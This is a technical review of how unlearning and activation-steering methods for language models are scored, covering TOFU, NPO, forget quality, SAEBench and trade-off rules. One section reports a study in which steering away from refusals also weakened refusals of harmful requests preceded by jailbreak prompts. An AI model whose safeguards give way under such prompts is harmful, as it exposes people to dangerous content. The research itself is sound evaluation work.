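They observed the collapse on *TOFU*, a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

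When Zhang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama 2 7B Chat, its performance on other questions quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. At the sixth training step on the 1% task, the model most closely resembled one that had never seen the forgotten authors, but it then diverged sharply. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that researchers could use to decide when to stop.

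Negative preference optimization (NPO), their alternative, compares the answer's current probability with its probability $p_0$ before unlearning:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

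$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}},$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. If $\beta = 1$, an answer that has become 100 times less likely has a weight of about 0.02 and barely affects training. If $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls that low only when the answer is $10^{20}$ times less likely. A 20-token answer reaches that point when each of its tokens becomes ten times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

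NPO slows the model's drift from its original weights but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, this distance grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. On TOFU, NPO's results levelled off after several passes through the data instead of collapsing.

### A perfect score for one repeated word

Li and colleagues used both methods to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10% of TOFU's authors. They then asked the gradient-ascent model for the professions of one author's parents. The original answer was that the father was a mechanic and the mother was a florist. The new answer was "always always always", repeated to the end.

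Three scores rated this answer, each treating a lower value as better forgetting. One was the probability of the original answer. Another was ROUGE-L, a form of the word-overlap score ROUGE that takes word order into account. The last came from TOFU's truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with a paraphrase of the right one:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

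Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is the paraphrase, and the $\hat a_i$ are wrong answers with similar wording (TOFU uses five). The exponents adjust for each answer's length in tokens. Li and colleagues report an inverted version, $\max(0, 1-R)$, which is close to 1 when the model strongly prefers the right answer.

All three scores were 0.00. The inverted truth ratio is zero whenever $R$ is 1 or more, whether the wrong answers are as likely as the right one or a thousand times likelier. A model that had never been trained on text about the author could easily get a higher, and therefore worse, ROUGE-L score, since a normal sentence with two invented professions might share a few words with the original.

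The NPO model failed differently, by still revealing a fact it was meant to forget. Li and colleagues asked it what language another author writes in. The original answer was that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience, and after unlearning the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." Yet the probability score had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20 and the inverted truth ratio from 0.63 to 0.34. ROUGE-L was low because the reply kept only "writes", "in" and "English" from the original answer, even though those words give away the fact.

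Li and colleagues attribute this to how softmax redistributes probability. Suppose a model gives 90% to the original answer, 8% to a paraphrase and 2% to an unrelated answer. If unlearning removes the original answer and leaves the other two logits unchanged, the paraphrase rises to 80%. They call this the squeezing effect. To test for it, they had another language model judge how similar answers were to the originals. The NPO model's answers were much more similar than those of a model trained without the forgotten authors. Gradient ascent also moved probability to paraphrases at first, but its later updates removed those too.

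On these scores, the ruined model does better than one that still reveals the fact, and both do much better than the original. A researcher therefore can't tell from a low score whether unlearning went too far or not far enough.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

When an unlearned model is compared with a reference model retrained without the forget set, the best score is the one closest to the reference's, rather than the lowest.

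TOFU's main measure, forget quality, makes this comparison with truth ratios. Maini and colleagues compute $R$ for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference, and then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of each model's ratios that lie below a cut-off, and takes the largest difference across all cut-offs. Forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as a pass.

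An invented example with five questions shows how this treats overshooting:

| Model | Truth ratios | Average inverted score | Largest difference | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.14 | | |
| Before unlearning | 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.008 |
| Close match | 0.7, 0.75, 0.95, 1.1, 1.15 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Overshot | 3, 5, 8, 10, 20 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.008 |

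The overshot model has the best inverted score of the four, better even than the reference, but it does as badly on forget quality as the model that has forgotten nothing.

Real models can behave this way. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the forget quality of gradient ascent rose briefly, then dropped to a tiny fraction of its peak as the model collapsed. When they combined NPO with ordinary training on the retain set, forget quality improved as they raised the retain set's weight from 0 to 2, and fell beyond that. They suggest that the retain set preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The result is a fluent sentence with wrong details, which is also what a retrained model produces.

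*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the reference can change a ranking. It presents a software framework for comparing unlearning methods and scores eight of them on TOFU. The table gives three of the eight, and higher numbers are better in every column. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
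|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

GradDiff has by far the highest forgetting score, three times that of a model with nothing to forget. Dorna and colleagues call this over-unlearning, and it lowers the privacy score. That score uses attacks that try to infer from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. Unusually poor performance on one set of texts can reveal that somebody tried to remove them.

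The privacy score requires a retrained model, which developers rarely have. Dorna and colleagues therefore left it out when tuning, and chose among 27 trials of each method by forgetting and utility alone. This may have favoured overshooting. With only those two scores, the harmonic mean they use to combine scores would rank GradDiff first at 0.87, while the retrained reference would get 0.47.

### When damage still matches the reference

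Comparing a model with a reference reveals damage only if the comparison includes something the damage changes. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made image classifiers forget one of ten classes. A method called UNSIR reduced a network's accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.00%, matching a retrained network that had never learned that class. But the UNSIR network's accuracy on the other nine classes was 27.55%, compared with 98.74% for the retrained network.

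UNSIR isn't always this destructive. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used it on the same set of images and kept 91.84% accuracy on the other classes, down from 93.98%. The paper mainly studies knowledge that survives inside a network, which it tests by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the network's internal features. After one method had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, the probe still recognised 92.49% of that class's images. Probe scores, like accuracy scores, need to be compared with those of a retrained network, because a probe can recognise many images of a class that the network never trained on. With the features of a network retrained without the forgotten class, the probe recognised 77.35% of the images. On a set of 100 classes, it recognised 85.20% with the retrained network's features and 79.00% with the unlearned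 network's.

Forget quality can also miss a broken model. The truth ratio compares only a few prepared answers with one another, so it doesn't measure whether the model can still write a sentence. A broken model passes if it ranks those answers roughly as a model that never learned the material would. Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods and found that, on the larger forget sets, models that reached high forget quality had become unusable. Some began to write gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even with methods that also trained on the retain set. The paper therefore reports forget quality beside a separate measure of general ability.

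The p-value also depends on the number of questions. With few questions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test may miss a large difference. TOFU's 10% task has 400 questions, and a model fails once the largest difference between the two shares reaches about 0.10. The 1% task has only 40 questions, and a model with a difference of 0.30 still passes. This may partly explain why more methods passed the 1% task in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. *TULIP* (2026), an unlearning method, uses forget quality both on TOFU and on a set of 20 questions about a sales contract, where even a model with a difference of 0.40 passes.

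The test also ignores which ratio belongs to which question, so two models could have the same overall spread of ratios but know entirely different answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared results for the original prepared answers with results for paraphrases, and found that forget quality also depended significantly on which of them the researchers used.

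A matching summary score is even weaker evidence. In Li and colleagues' main comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, NPO's combined score for memorisation was 0.58, the same as the retrained model's. That NPO model had also trained on the retain set, so it may have leaked less than the one that answered "English". But the combined score would not have revealed a leak that was worded differently.

### The cost of retraining

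TOFU's reference model is practical to train because the forget set enters only in a short final stage of training. Maini and colleagues train an existing model for five passes over a few thousand questions, and they make the reference by repeating that stage without the questions about the forgotten authors. If the unwanted data were spread through a large model's original training text, a developer would have to repeat the whole training to make a reference.

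One retrained model may not be enough, because training involves chance, so two retrained models will differ. A 2023 competition on unlearning asked for more than 500 copies of each model to measure this variation, but Maini and colleagues consider that infeasible for language models. Yong and colleagues trained ten small image networks and checked whether each unlearned network fell within the range of differences among those ten. They treat a result outside the range as a sign of failure, but don't treat a result inside it as proof of success.

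When full retraining is impossible, Yoon and colleagues suggest using a version of the model saved before the forget data entered training, or repeating the experiment at a smaller scale. They ask researchers to state what the substitute does and doesn't approximate. An earlier version, for example, will also lack everything the model later learned from data it was supposed to keep.

### Tests of the metrics themselves

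Dorna and colleagues also tested twelve unlearning metrics on 30 models trained on TOFU's forget-set facts, presented in various forms, and 30 trained on similar data without those facts. A good metric should separate the two groups, so they rated each one by the chance that a model trained on the facts scores higher than a model trained without them. A version of the truth ratio did best, at 0.95. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must see before it can complete the rest word for word, reached 0.92, and ROUGE reached 0.79.

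They then tested how stable each metric was on about 400 unlearned models. They first excluded every model that had lost more than 20% of its utility, since nobody would use one in practice. They compressed the remaining models' weights to 4-bit numbers, or briefly trained the models on the forget set again, and measured whether the supposedly forgotten knowledge returned. Extraction strength ranked highest overall.

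Neither part of the test includes ruined models. The 60 models in the first part came from ordinary training, and the filter removed badly damaged ones from the second. The results therefore can't show whether a metric counts damage as forgetting. A metric could give "always always always" a perfect score without doing worse on the test. Models that wrote gibberish only on the forget set may have passed the filter, but the test didn't penalize metrics for rating them highly.

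Part of the scoring even rewarded damage. For compression, Dorna and colleagues used the formula $\min(m/m', 1)$, where $m$ is the metric before compression and $m'$ is its value afterwards, with higher values meaning more remaining knowledge. If compression harms a model's writing and ROUGE falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the formula gives ROUGE a perfect stability score of 1. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, replaced it with

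$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|},$$

which gives 0.5 in this example and treats a rise and a fall alike.

Lee and colleagues compared 20 metrics, using 150 unlearned models for the stability tests. Their own metric, the Unlearning Depth Score, ranked first in stability and in separating models with the facts from models without them (0.971). It copies internal states from the unlearned model into the original one, which still knows the facts, and measures how far the log probability of the right answer falls. It then divides this fall by the fall that a retrained model's states cause at the same layer. A result near 0 means the original model can still recover the answer from the copied states, and a result of 1 means the states contain no more of the answer than a retrained model's do.

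This comparison also left out models with less than 80% of the original utility, so it has the same gap as the earlier one. The new metric can't detect overshooting, because it caps every result at 1. Suppose the retrained model's states lower the log probability by 1.3. An unlearned model whose states also lower it by 1.3 scores 1, and so does a ruined model whose scrambled states lower it by 6. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and advise researchers to check general ability as well.

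They also offer a version that doesn't need a retrained model and ranks models by the raw fall alone. Its ranking of the 150 models was almost identical to the full metric's (correlation 0.994). But without the cap or the reference, the model with the most scrambled states would probably rank first. The close agreement doesn't rule this out, because the full metric would also give such a model its highest score.

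### Whether suppression is enough

Yoon and colleagues think the word "unlearning" has contributed to these problems, and want to reserve it for removing the influence of a specified set of data. By their definition, an unlearning method succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ is the distribution of models that the method produces, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ is the distribution that retraining without the data would produce, and $\tau$ is the largest difference a researcher will accept. Researchers may choose different measures of distance, but the reference is always retraining. Yoon and colleagues would call other goals by other names, such as suppression for making an answer unlikely and refusal for teaching a model to decline.

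By this standard, a study can misuse a sound benchmark. TOFU comes with a retrained reference model, but Yoon and colleagues note that some later studies use only its questions and count it as success when a model no longer answers them correctly. WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, specifies no retrained reference and measures success by low accuracy.

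Their main argument for the stricter definition is that a model can gain abilities that go beyond the data it was trained on. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. If the model refuses those particular problems, it passes any test that looks for missing answers, but it may still reason better because of the solutions, and a model retrained without them would lack that improvement. If the retrained model could do the mathematics anyway, the unlearned model should be able to as well, and losing the ability would count as a failure.

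The main objection is that many people who use unlearning only want to stop a model from revealing something. Yoon and colleagues accept that this is often enough when the goal is to control what a model outputs. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that repeated words or excessive "I don't know" answers may be tolerable if the only aim is to prevent undesirable content. For dangerous knowledge, a retrained model may even be the wrong target. If a fact about making a pathogen also appears in data that the developer kept, the retrained model will still contain it, and so should a correctly unlearned model, but a safety team would want it gone.

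That seems right for gibberish in response to dangerous questions, but the tolerance can't extend to damage elsewhere. Li and colleagues applied GradDiff and RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text, to the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64% to 27% with GradDiff and to 29% with RMU, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 58% to 43% with GradDiff but only to 55% with RMU. A safety team that chose the method with the lower biology score would pick GradDiff, giving up 12 points of general knowledge for 2 points of extra suppression.

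Suppression also has to last. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which rephrasing a question, training the model a little further or compressing its weights brought back answers that had seemed forgotten. Lee and colleagues found an average Unlearning Depth Score of only 0.08 for a model trained to answer "I don't know" about TOFU's forgotten authors. An operator who keeps the weights private and monitors usage might accept such a low score, but a developer who publishes the weights has much less reason to, since anyone can then retrain the model or read its internal states.

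## Success metrics that resist damage

Researchers who select interventions by a score can change the score so that interventions that break the model no longer rank first, or keep the score and exclude candidates that do too much damage. Either way, they have to decide in advance which kinds of damage to measure or prevent, and an intervention that does another kind can still rank first.

### Composite scores

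A composite score combines the intended effect and its side effects in one number. For their steering benchmark, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, rate each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expresses the concept ($c$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it is ($f$). They combine the ratings with the harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

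which falls to zero if any one rating does. Suppose a strongly steered model writes fluent sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge when someone asks for a recipe. The answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency. The ordinary mean would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. A gentler push that earns 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, so a search for the highest harmonic mean would choose it over the stronger one.

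This protection depends on combining each answer's ratings before averaging across answers. Suppose half of a method's answers are rated 2, 0 and 2, and the other half, on which steering had no effect, are rated 0, 2 and 2. Every answer then has a harmonic mean of zero. But the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, so a researcher who averages first would give a respectable score to a method that never produced a good answer.

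The benchmark also uses half of the instructions to choose each method's strength and the other half to compute the reported score, which guards against settings that score well by chance.

The composite can't detect damage to an ability it doesn't measure. A model that can no longer do arithmetic may still score 2, 2 and 2 for its answers about cooking. SteerScope's longer list of eleven side effects reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, doesn't combine its results, on the grounds that any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

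A composite score also depends on how well people searched for candidates with each method. In the original benchmark, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights.

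### Limits on lost ability

A researcher can instead keep effect size as the score and reject any intervention that costs too much:

$$\max_i \; E_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_i \le b,$$

where $E_i$ is the effect of intervention $i$, $D_i$ its measured damage and $b$ the limit.

*SAEBench* uses this rule to test unlearning. The researchers look for features that are often active on text about dangerous biology and rarely active on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these features becomes active, they set it to a negative value. They try 16 settings, which differ in how many features they change, how strictly they select them and how negative the value is. They discard every setting that doesn't keep accuracy above 99% on MMLU questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing. They report the lowest accuracy on WMDP's biology questions among the remaining settings. Both tests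 use only questions that the original model answers correctly in every order of the options, so accuracy starts at 100% and lucky guesses hardly matter. A setting that reduced the model to guessing would get about 25% on the MMLU questions and be discarded.

The choice of limit can decide which intervention wins. In the earlier example, interventions A, B and C lowered accuracy on other questions by 2, 20 and 55 points. A limit of 5 points selects A, a limit of 25 selects B, and a limit of 60 selects C, which ruins the model.

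The limit on acceptable damage can also change which method ranks first in real comparisons. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) studied concept erasure, which removes information about one property, such as gender, from a model's activations and should leave other information, such as profession, intact. They measured what remained by training a new classifier to predict the erased property and comparing its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common class. When they allowed a loss of at most 1 point of accuracy on the other property, the MANCE+ variant left the least information, with the classifier 1.4 points above guessing, compared with 1.6 for MANCE++. When they allowed a loss of up to 3 points, the order reversed, with the classifier 1.0 points above guessing for MANCE+ and 0.0 for MANCE++.

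A strict limit also needs a large test. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), which developed the method that the benchmark follows, had 300 suitable MMLU questions for a version of Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy above 99% then allows only two new mistakes, so a single question can decide whether a setting passes. Picking the largest effect among the settings that pass also favours those that were lucky on the ability test, so the winner needs a second ability test on new questions.

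More questions of the same kind won't reveal damage to a different ability. In a comparison of unlearning methods in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), models trained with gradient ascent and SCRUB both scored 99.46 on MMLU. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, they scored 7.39 and 6.51 respectively, a gap several times larger than the standard deviation between runs (0.13). Judged by a limit on MMLU alone, the two methods would look equally harmless. Both models still scored about 98 on the questions they were supposed to forget, so neither had unlearned much.

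Farrell and colleagues found that the ranking of two unlearning methods could reverse depending on which ability they tested for damage. They compared changing sparse autoencoder features with RMU, which disrupts activations on hazardous text. At similar levels of unlearning, RMU did less harm to accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions, but changing features did less harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text.

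### Trade-off curves

With a fixed limit on damage, researchers compare methods at only one level of damage, and the ranking may differ at another. To compare methods across levels, they vary each method's strength and plot the effect against the damage at every setting.

Suppose method X has an effect of 30 points when it reduces the model's ability by 5 points, and 60 when it reduces it by 20. Method Y has effects of 40 and 50 at the same two levels of damage. If one team publishes X at its stronger setting and another publishes Y at its weaker one, X seems to have the larger effect (60 against 40) and Y seems to be less damaging. Both impressions come from the settings the teams chose. Y is better if the most ability someone will give up is 5 points, and X is better if they will give up 20.

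A curve can also show where extra strength stops increasing the effect. Farrell and colleagues followed one feature in Gemma 2B while the model answered a biology question. Setting the feature to zero changed nothing. The right answer began to lose probability at settings between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model chose one wrong answer with a probability above 99%. The answer probabilities barely moved from there to −200, while the added error on ordinary text grew by several orders of magnitude but remained very small. A setting of −200 therefore scores about the same as −20 when only the effect on this question is measured.

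Researchers can also hold the effect constant and compare the damage. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) adjusts steering methods until their outputs express the concept equally strongly on average, then compares the perplexity of those outputs.

Testing a single strength still makes sense, since an operator has to pick one. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) chooses each method's strength on separate calibration data and holds it fixed while testing control, general abilities and performance under stress. It prefers a strength from a range that performs about equally well over an isolated peak, which may be a fluke. However, it chooses the strength for control alone. A method could fail the ability test at that strength even though a slightly lower one would have passed with almost the same effect, and only a curve of results across strengths would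 show this.

Curves, like limits, miss any damage the researcher didn't measure. They can also make methods with many adjustable settings look better than they are, because those methods get more chances at a lucky result.

### Specificity scores

A broad test of ability may miss harm to behaviour closely related to the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé therefore distinguish three kinds of specificity. They studied steering that stops models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play.

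- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- Control specificity means that related behaviour survives. Here, the model should still refuse truly harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives under changed conditions, such as when a jailbreak prompt precedes the harmful request.

The experiments covered five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how steering changed the model's scores in four of the 20 combinations, all on scales from 0 to 1. Safety is one minus a classifier's rating of how harmful the answers are.

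| Model and method | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU accuracy | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, partial orthogonalization | +0.09 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, difference of means | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised vector | +0.04 | −0.29 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

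Safety fell by 0.05 to 0.30 under jailbreaks in all 20 combinations but mostly held on plain harmful requests. This fits the way Goyal and Daumé chose the strengths. They maximized compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones, a measure that penalized lost refusals on plain requests but didn't account for jailbreaks. They also found that jailbreak prompts move the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model answer harmless requests will therefore tend to make it answer disguised harmful requests too. Adding known jailbreaks to the selection rule might help, but they warn that the protection may not extend to new attacks.

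The last row shows why one kind of specificity can't replace the others. Of the five methods tested on Qwen, the supervised vector did the least harm to safety under jailbreaks, but it cut MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33 and badly damaged fluency. A model that answers everything poorly may look safe because its harmful answers are poor too.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, measure specificity for patches meant to change one fact about a thing and leave its other facts alone. For example, the researcher patches part of an activation from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. If the patch carries only the continent, "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with "Asia", while "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French". The score for an attribute is

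$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}),$$

where Cause is the share of prompts on which the target attribute takes the other entity's value, and Iso is the share on which the remaining attributes keep their original values. Idealised cases show how the score behaves:

| Patch | Cause | Iso | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the continent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
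| Turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ruins the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A patch that damages the model scores lowest because both parts of the metric require a specific answer. But either kind of useless patch gets 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is a small achievement. Using the harmonic mean of the two parts would give both kinds zero. *SAEBench* includes a version of this test in which a method trained directly for the task reached 0.87, which is a practical guide to how high scores can go.

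The score can also penalize consistency. If a patch makes a model place Paris in Japan, a model that reasons well should also change the continent to Asia, but this lowers Iso. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be separable in a given model. And since the score depends only on outputs, a trained patch can score highly through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as DAS did in GPT-2's MLP.

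Specificity scores based on lost accuracy are also hard to compare between models that start at different accuracies. One test in *SAEBench* removes the features for one class of text, then takes the accuracy lost on that class minus the average accuracy lost on other classes. Features from a network with random weights scored higher on this test than features from the trained network. *SAEBench* cautions against reading much into this result, because classifiers trained on the random network's activations were much less accurate to begin with.

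### Targets instead of maxima

All the rules so far reward a larger effect until the side effects become too severe. A target removes that reward by specifying the desired amount of change.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) applies this to requests to rewrite a text. It describes each text by several features on scales from 0 to 1, such as reading difficulty. If the user's request corresponds to the point $z^*$ and the model's text lies at $\hat z$, the steering error is the distance

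$$\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert.$$

Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5, and the user wants the difficulty raised to 0.6 with no change in formality. The model returns a text at 0.9 and 0.7. It overshoots the difficulty target by 0.3, as much as the whole change the user asked for, and raises formality by 0.2 as a side effect, so the total error is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2}$, or about 0.36. A score that rewarded difficulty would rate this text above one that matched the request exactly.

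A gentler version stops rewarding the effect beyond a certain size. When Stoehr and colleagues train an intervention to make answer $c$ more likely than answer $w$, the penalty for falling short is

$$\max(0,\; z_w - z_c + m),$$

where $z_w$ and $z_c$ are the logits and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 1, the optimizer gains nothing by pushing the logit difference from 1 to 10. Overshooting costs nothing in this term either, so they rely on a separate penalty for disturbing other tokens.

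Some targets come from a reference, such as whole-state patching for learned directions or a retrained model for unlearning. In concept erasure, Avitan and colleagues aim for the accuracy a classifier would get by always guessing the most common class. If that accuracy is 60%, a classifier that gets 55% on the edited activations is 5 points off target, and so is one that gets 65%.

Researchers can combine a target with a limit on damage. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers a model between calm and stormy prose as it continues passages from Joseph Conrad's novel. Using 4,480 continuations, the researchers kept only the steering configurations whose text averaged above 2.5 for coherence. They then chose the most coherent ones closest to a series of evenly spaced intensities. The eight they chose had an average coherence of 3.5. The same language-model judge gave Conrad's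 own passages 4.91, so the limit excluded the worst damage but accepted text much less coherent than the original.

An average can make texts look closer to the target than they are. If half of the texts overshoot by 0.3 and half undershoot by 0.3, their average is on target, although every text missed. Measuring the error for each text before averaging prevents this. It doesn't help if the target is wrong, or if the damage affects a feature the metric leaves out. For example, nonsense can have the requested reading difficulty, so a metric that measures only reading difficulty would count it as a success.

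### Outcomes that need competence

Nonsensical output is much less likely to count as a success if the metric requires a correct result. This is why the jailbreak tax is based on correct answers rather than the absence of refusals.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to steering and includes tasks that take several steps. In one set, a model acting as an agent has to decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no tool is suitable. On Qwen3-8B, a steering method based on the main direction of variation in activations got 42.00% on this decision, and prompting got 40.50%. On the follow-up score, which measures what happens later in the interaction, steering got 16.25% and prompting got 24.50%. A researcher who scored only the first decision would have picked steering, even though it did worse later in the interaction.

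Even outcomes that a program can check differ in how much competence they require. The same benchmark includes five format rules for steering: writing in lowercase, using a single sentence, avoiding commas, ending with a question, and ending with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" Endless repetition of one lowercase word would pass at least the lowercase and comma rules, but it could not pass the last one. Cai and colleagues also measure whether the model keeps its other abilities, which helps detect some of the damage that the format checks miss.

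Requiring a correct result still leaves other abilities unprotected, as in Gan and Isola's search. It also doesn't suit researchers who want a model to forget something or to refuse, because their goal is for an answer to disappear. They have to add a second test in which the model must succeed at something else.

### Limits on the intervention itself

Measurements of damage always miss some of it, so some researchers restrict the intervention before they look at its effects. The simplest restriction is a norm budget, such as the fixed vector length in Mack's search for unknown behaviours. A norm budget limits damage but doesn't rule it out.

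Another option is to rotate the activation without changing its length. This can backfire at high strengths because rotation shrinks the component along the original direction. Rotating an activation of length 100 by 80 degrees leaves only about 17 units along that direction, while adding a perpendicular vector would leave all 100. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports that letting the length grow modestly at high strengths can substantially reduce perplexity with little change in the concept. Other factors also matter, since one of two methods that preserved length produced much higher perplexity than the other.

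A more direct approach is to keep the activation within the range that natural activations occupy. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour, and reduce them to their main directions of variation. For each new activation $h$ and steering vector $v$, they choose

$$\alpha^* = \max \alpha \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(h + \alpha v) \le d_{0.95}.$$

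Here $d$ is the distance from the average of the collected activations, scaled by how much they vary in each direction, and $d_{0.95}$ is the distance within which 95% of them lie. If no strength brings the activation inside the range, they use the one that brings it closest.

Suppose the collected activations are one-dimensional and normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The limit is then 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, so the upper edge is at about 13.9. An activation at 4 is pushed by 9.9, while one at 9 is pushed by only 4.9.

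Averaged over seven tasks, this method had a higher steering score than a fixed-strength method and another adaptive one on five of the six models tested. But on MMLU questions, steering made the two Qwen models perform worse, giving them negative scores of −0.28 and −0.49. The rule also takes the largest strength allowed, which puts most activations at the edge of the natural range, farther from the average than 95% of real examples. And it can't detect departures from that range in directions that the reduction to main directions has removed.

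Avitan and colleagues restrict the direction of each change as well as its size. Their method, MANCE, repeats these steps for every activation:

1. Train a classifier to predict the concept, and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
2. Find the natural activations nearest to the current one, and work out the main directions in which they differ from one another.
3. Keep only the part of the classifier's direction that lies along those natural directions.
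4. Move the activation that way, by no more than a set fraction of its average distance to its neighbours.

MANCE++ first applies two simpler erasure methods. To test the restriction, the researchers ran a version that moved every activation straight along the classifier's direction with the same step size. They used 39 combinations of language model and concept. The table shows how far above guessing the new classifier's accuracy remained. The numbers in brackets are the combinations in which the method stayed within the limit.

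| Allowed loss on other information | MANCE++ | Without the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 (33) | 5.7 (20) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37) | 9.8 (30) |
| 5 points | 0.0 (38) | 10.0 (32) |
| 10 points | 0.0 (39) | 9.8 (33) |

The unrestricted version seems to get worse as the limit loosens, even though a looser limit only adds options for any single task. The average rises because it then includes harder combinations. Readers need both the average and the number of combinations it covers, because a low average over a few easy cases can look better than it is.

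The results are good evidence that staying near natural activations reduces damage, but they don't show which part of the restriction matters, because the comparison removed the limit on direction and the cap on distance together. Avitan and colleagues also chose each method's best step using the same test data they used to report its performance, which may favor methods that take many steps. They measured damage only on the properties they selected, and they used classifiers trained on the activations instead of text from the steered model.

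An activation can be within the natural range and still be wrong for the prompt. For example, steering can remove a refusal by moving a harmful request's activation to where those of harmless requests lie. Keeping activations within the natural range therefore reduces the risk of producing incoherent text or activating normally unused pathways, but it can't replace a test of the behaviour that should stay the same.

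### What each metric catches and misses

Researchers can combine these rules, for example by searching only within the natural range and then choosing the largest effect that passes an ability limit. A combination helps most when the second rule excludes damaging interventions that the first one allows.

| Metric or rule | Failure it catches | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean of effect and quality | Strong effects in irrelevant or incoherent answers | Loss of any ability outside the composite |
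| Limit on lost ability | General collapse on the tested ability | Damage elsewhere, and lucky passes on a small test |
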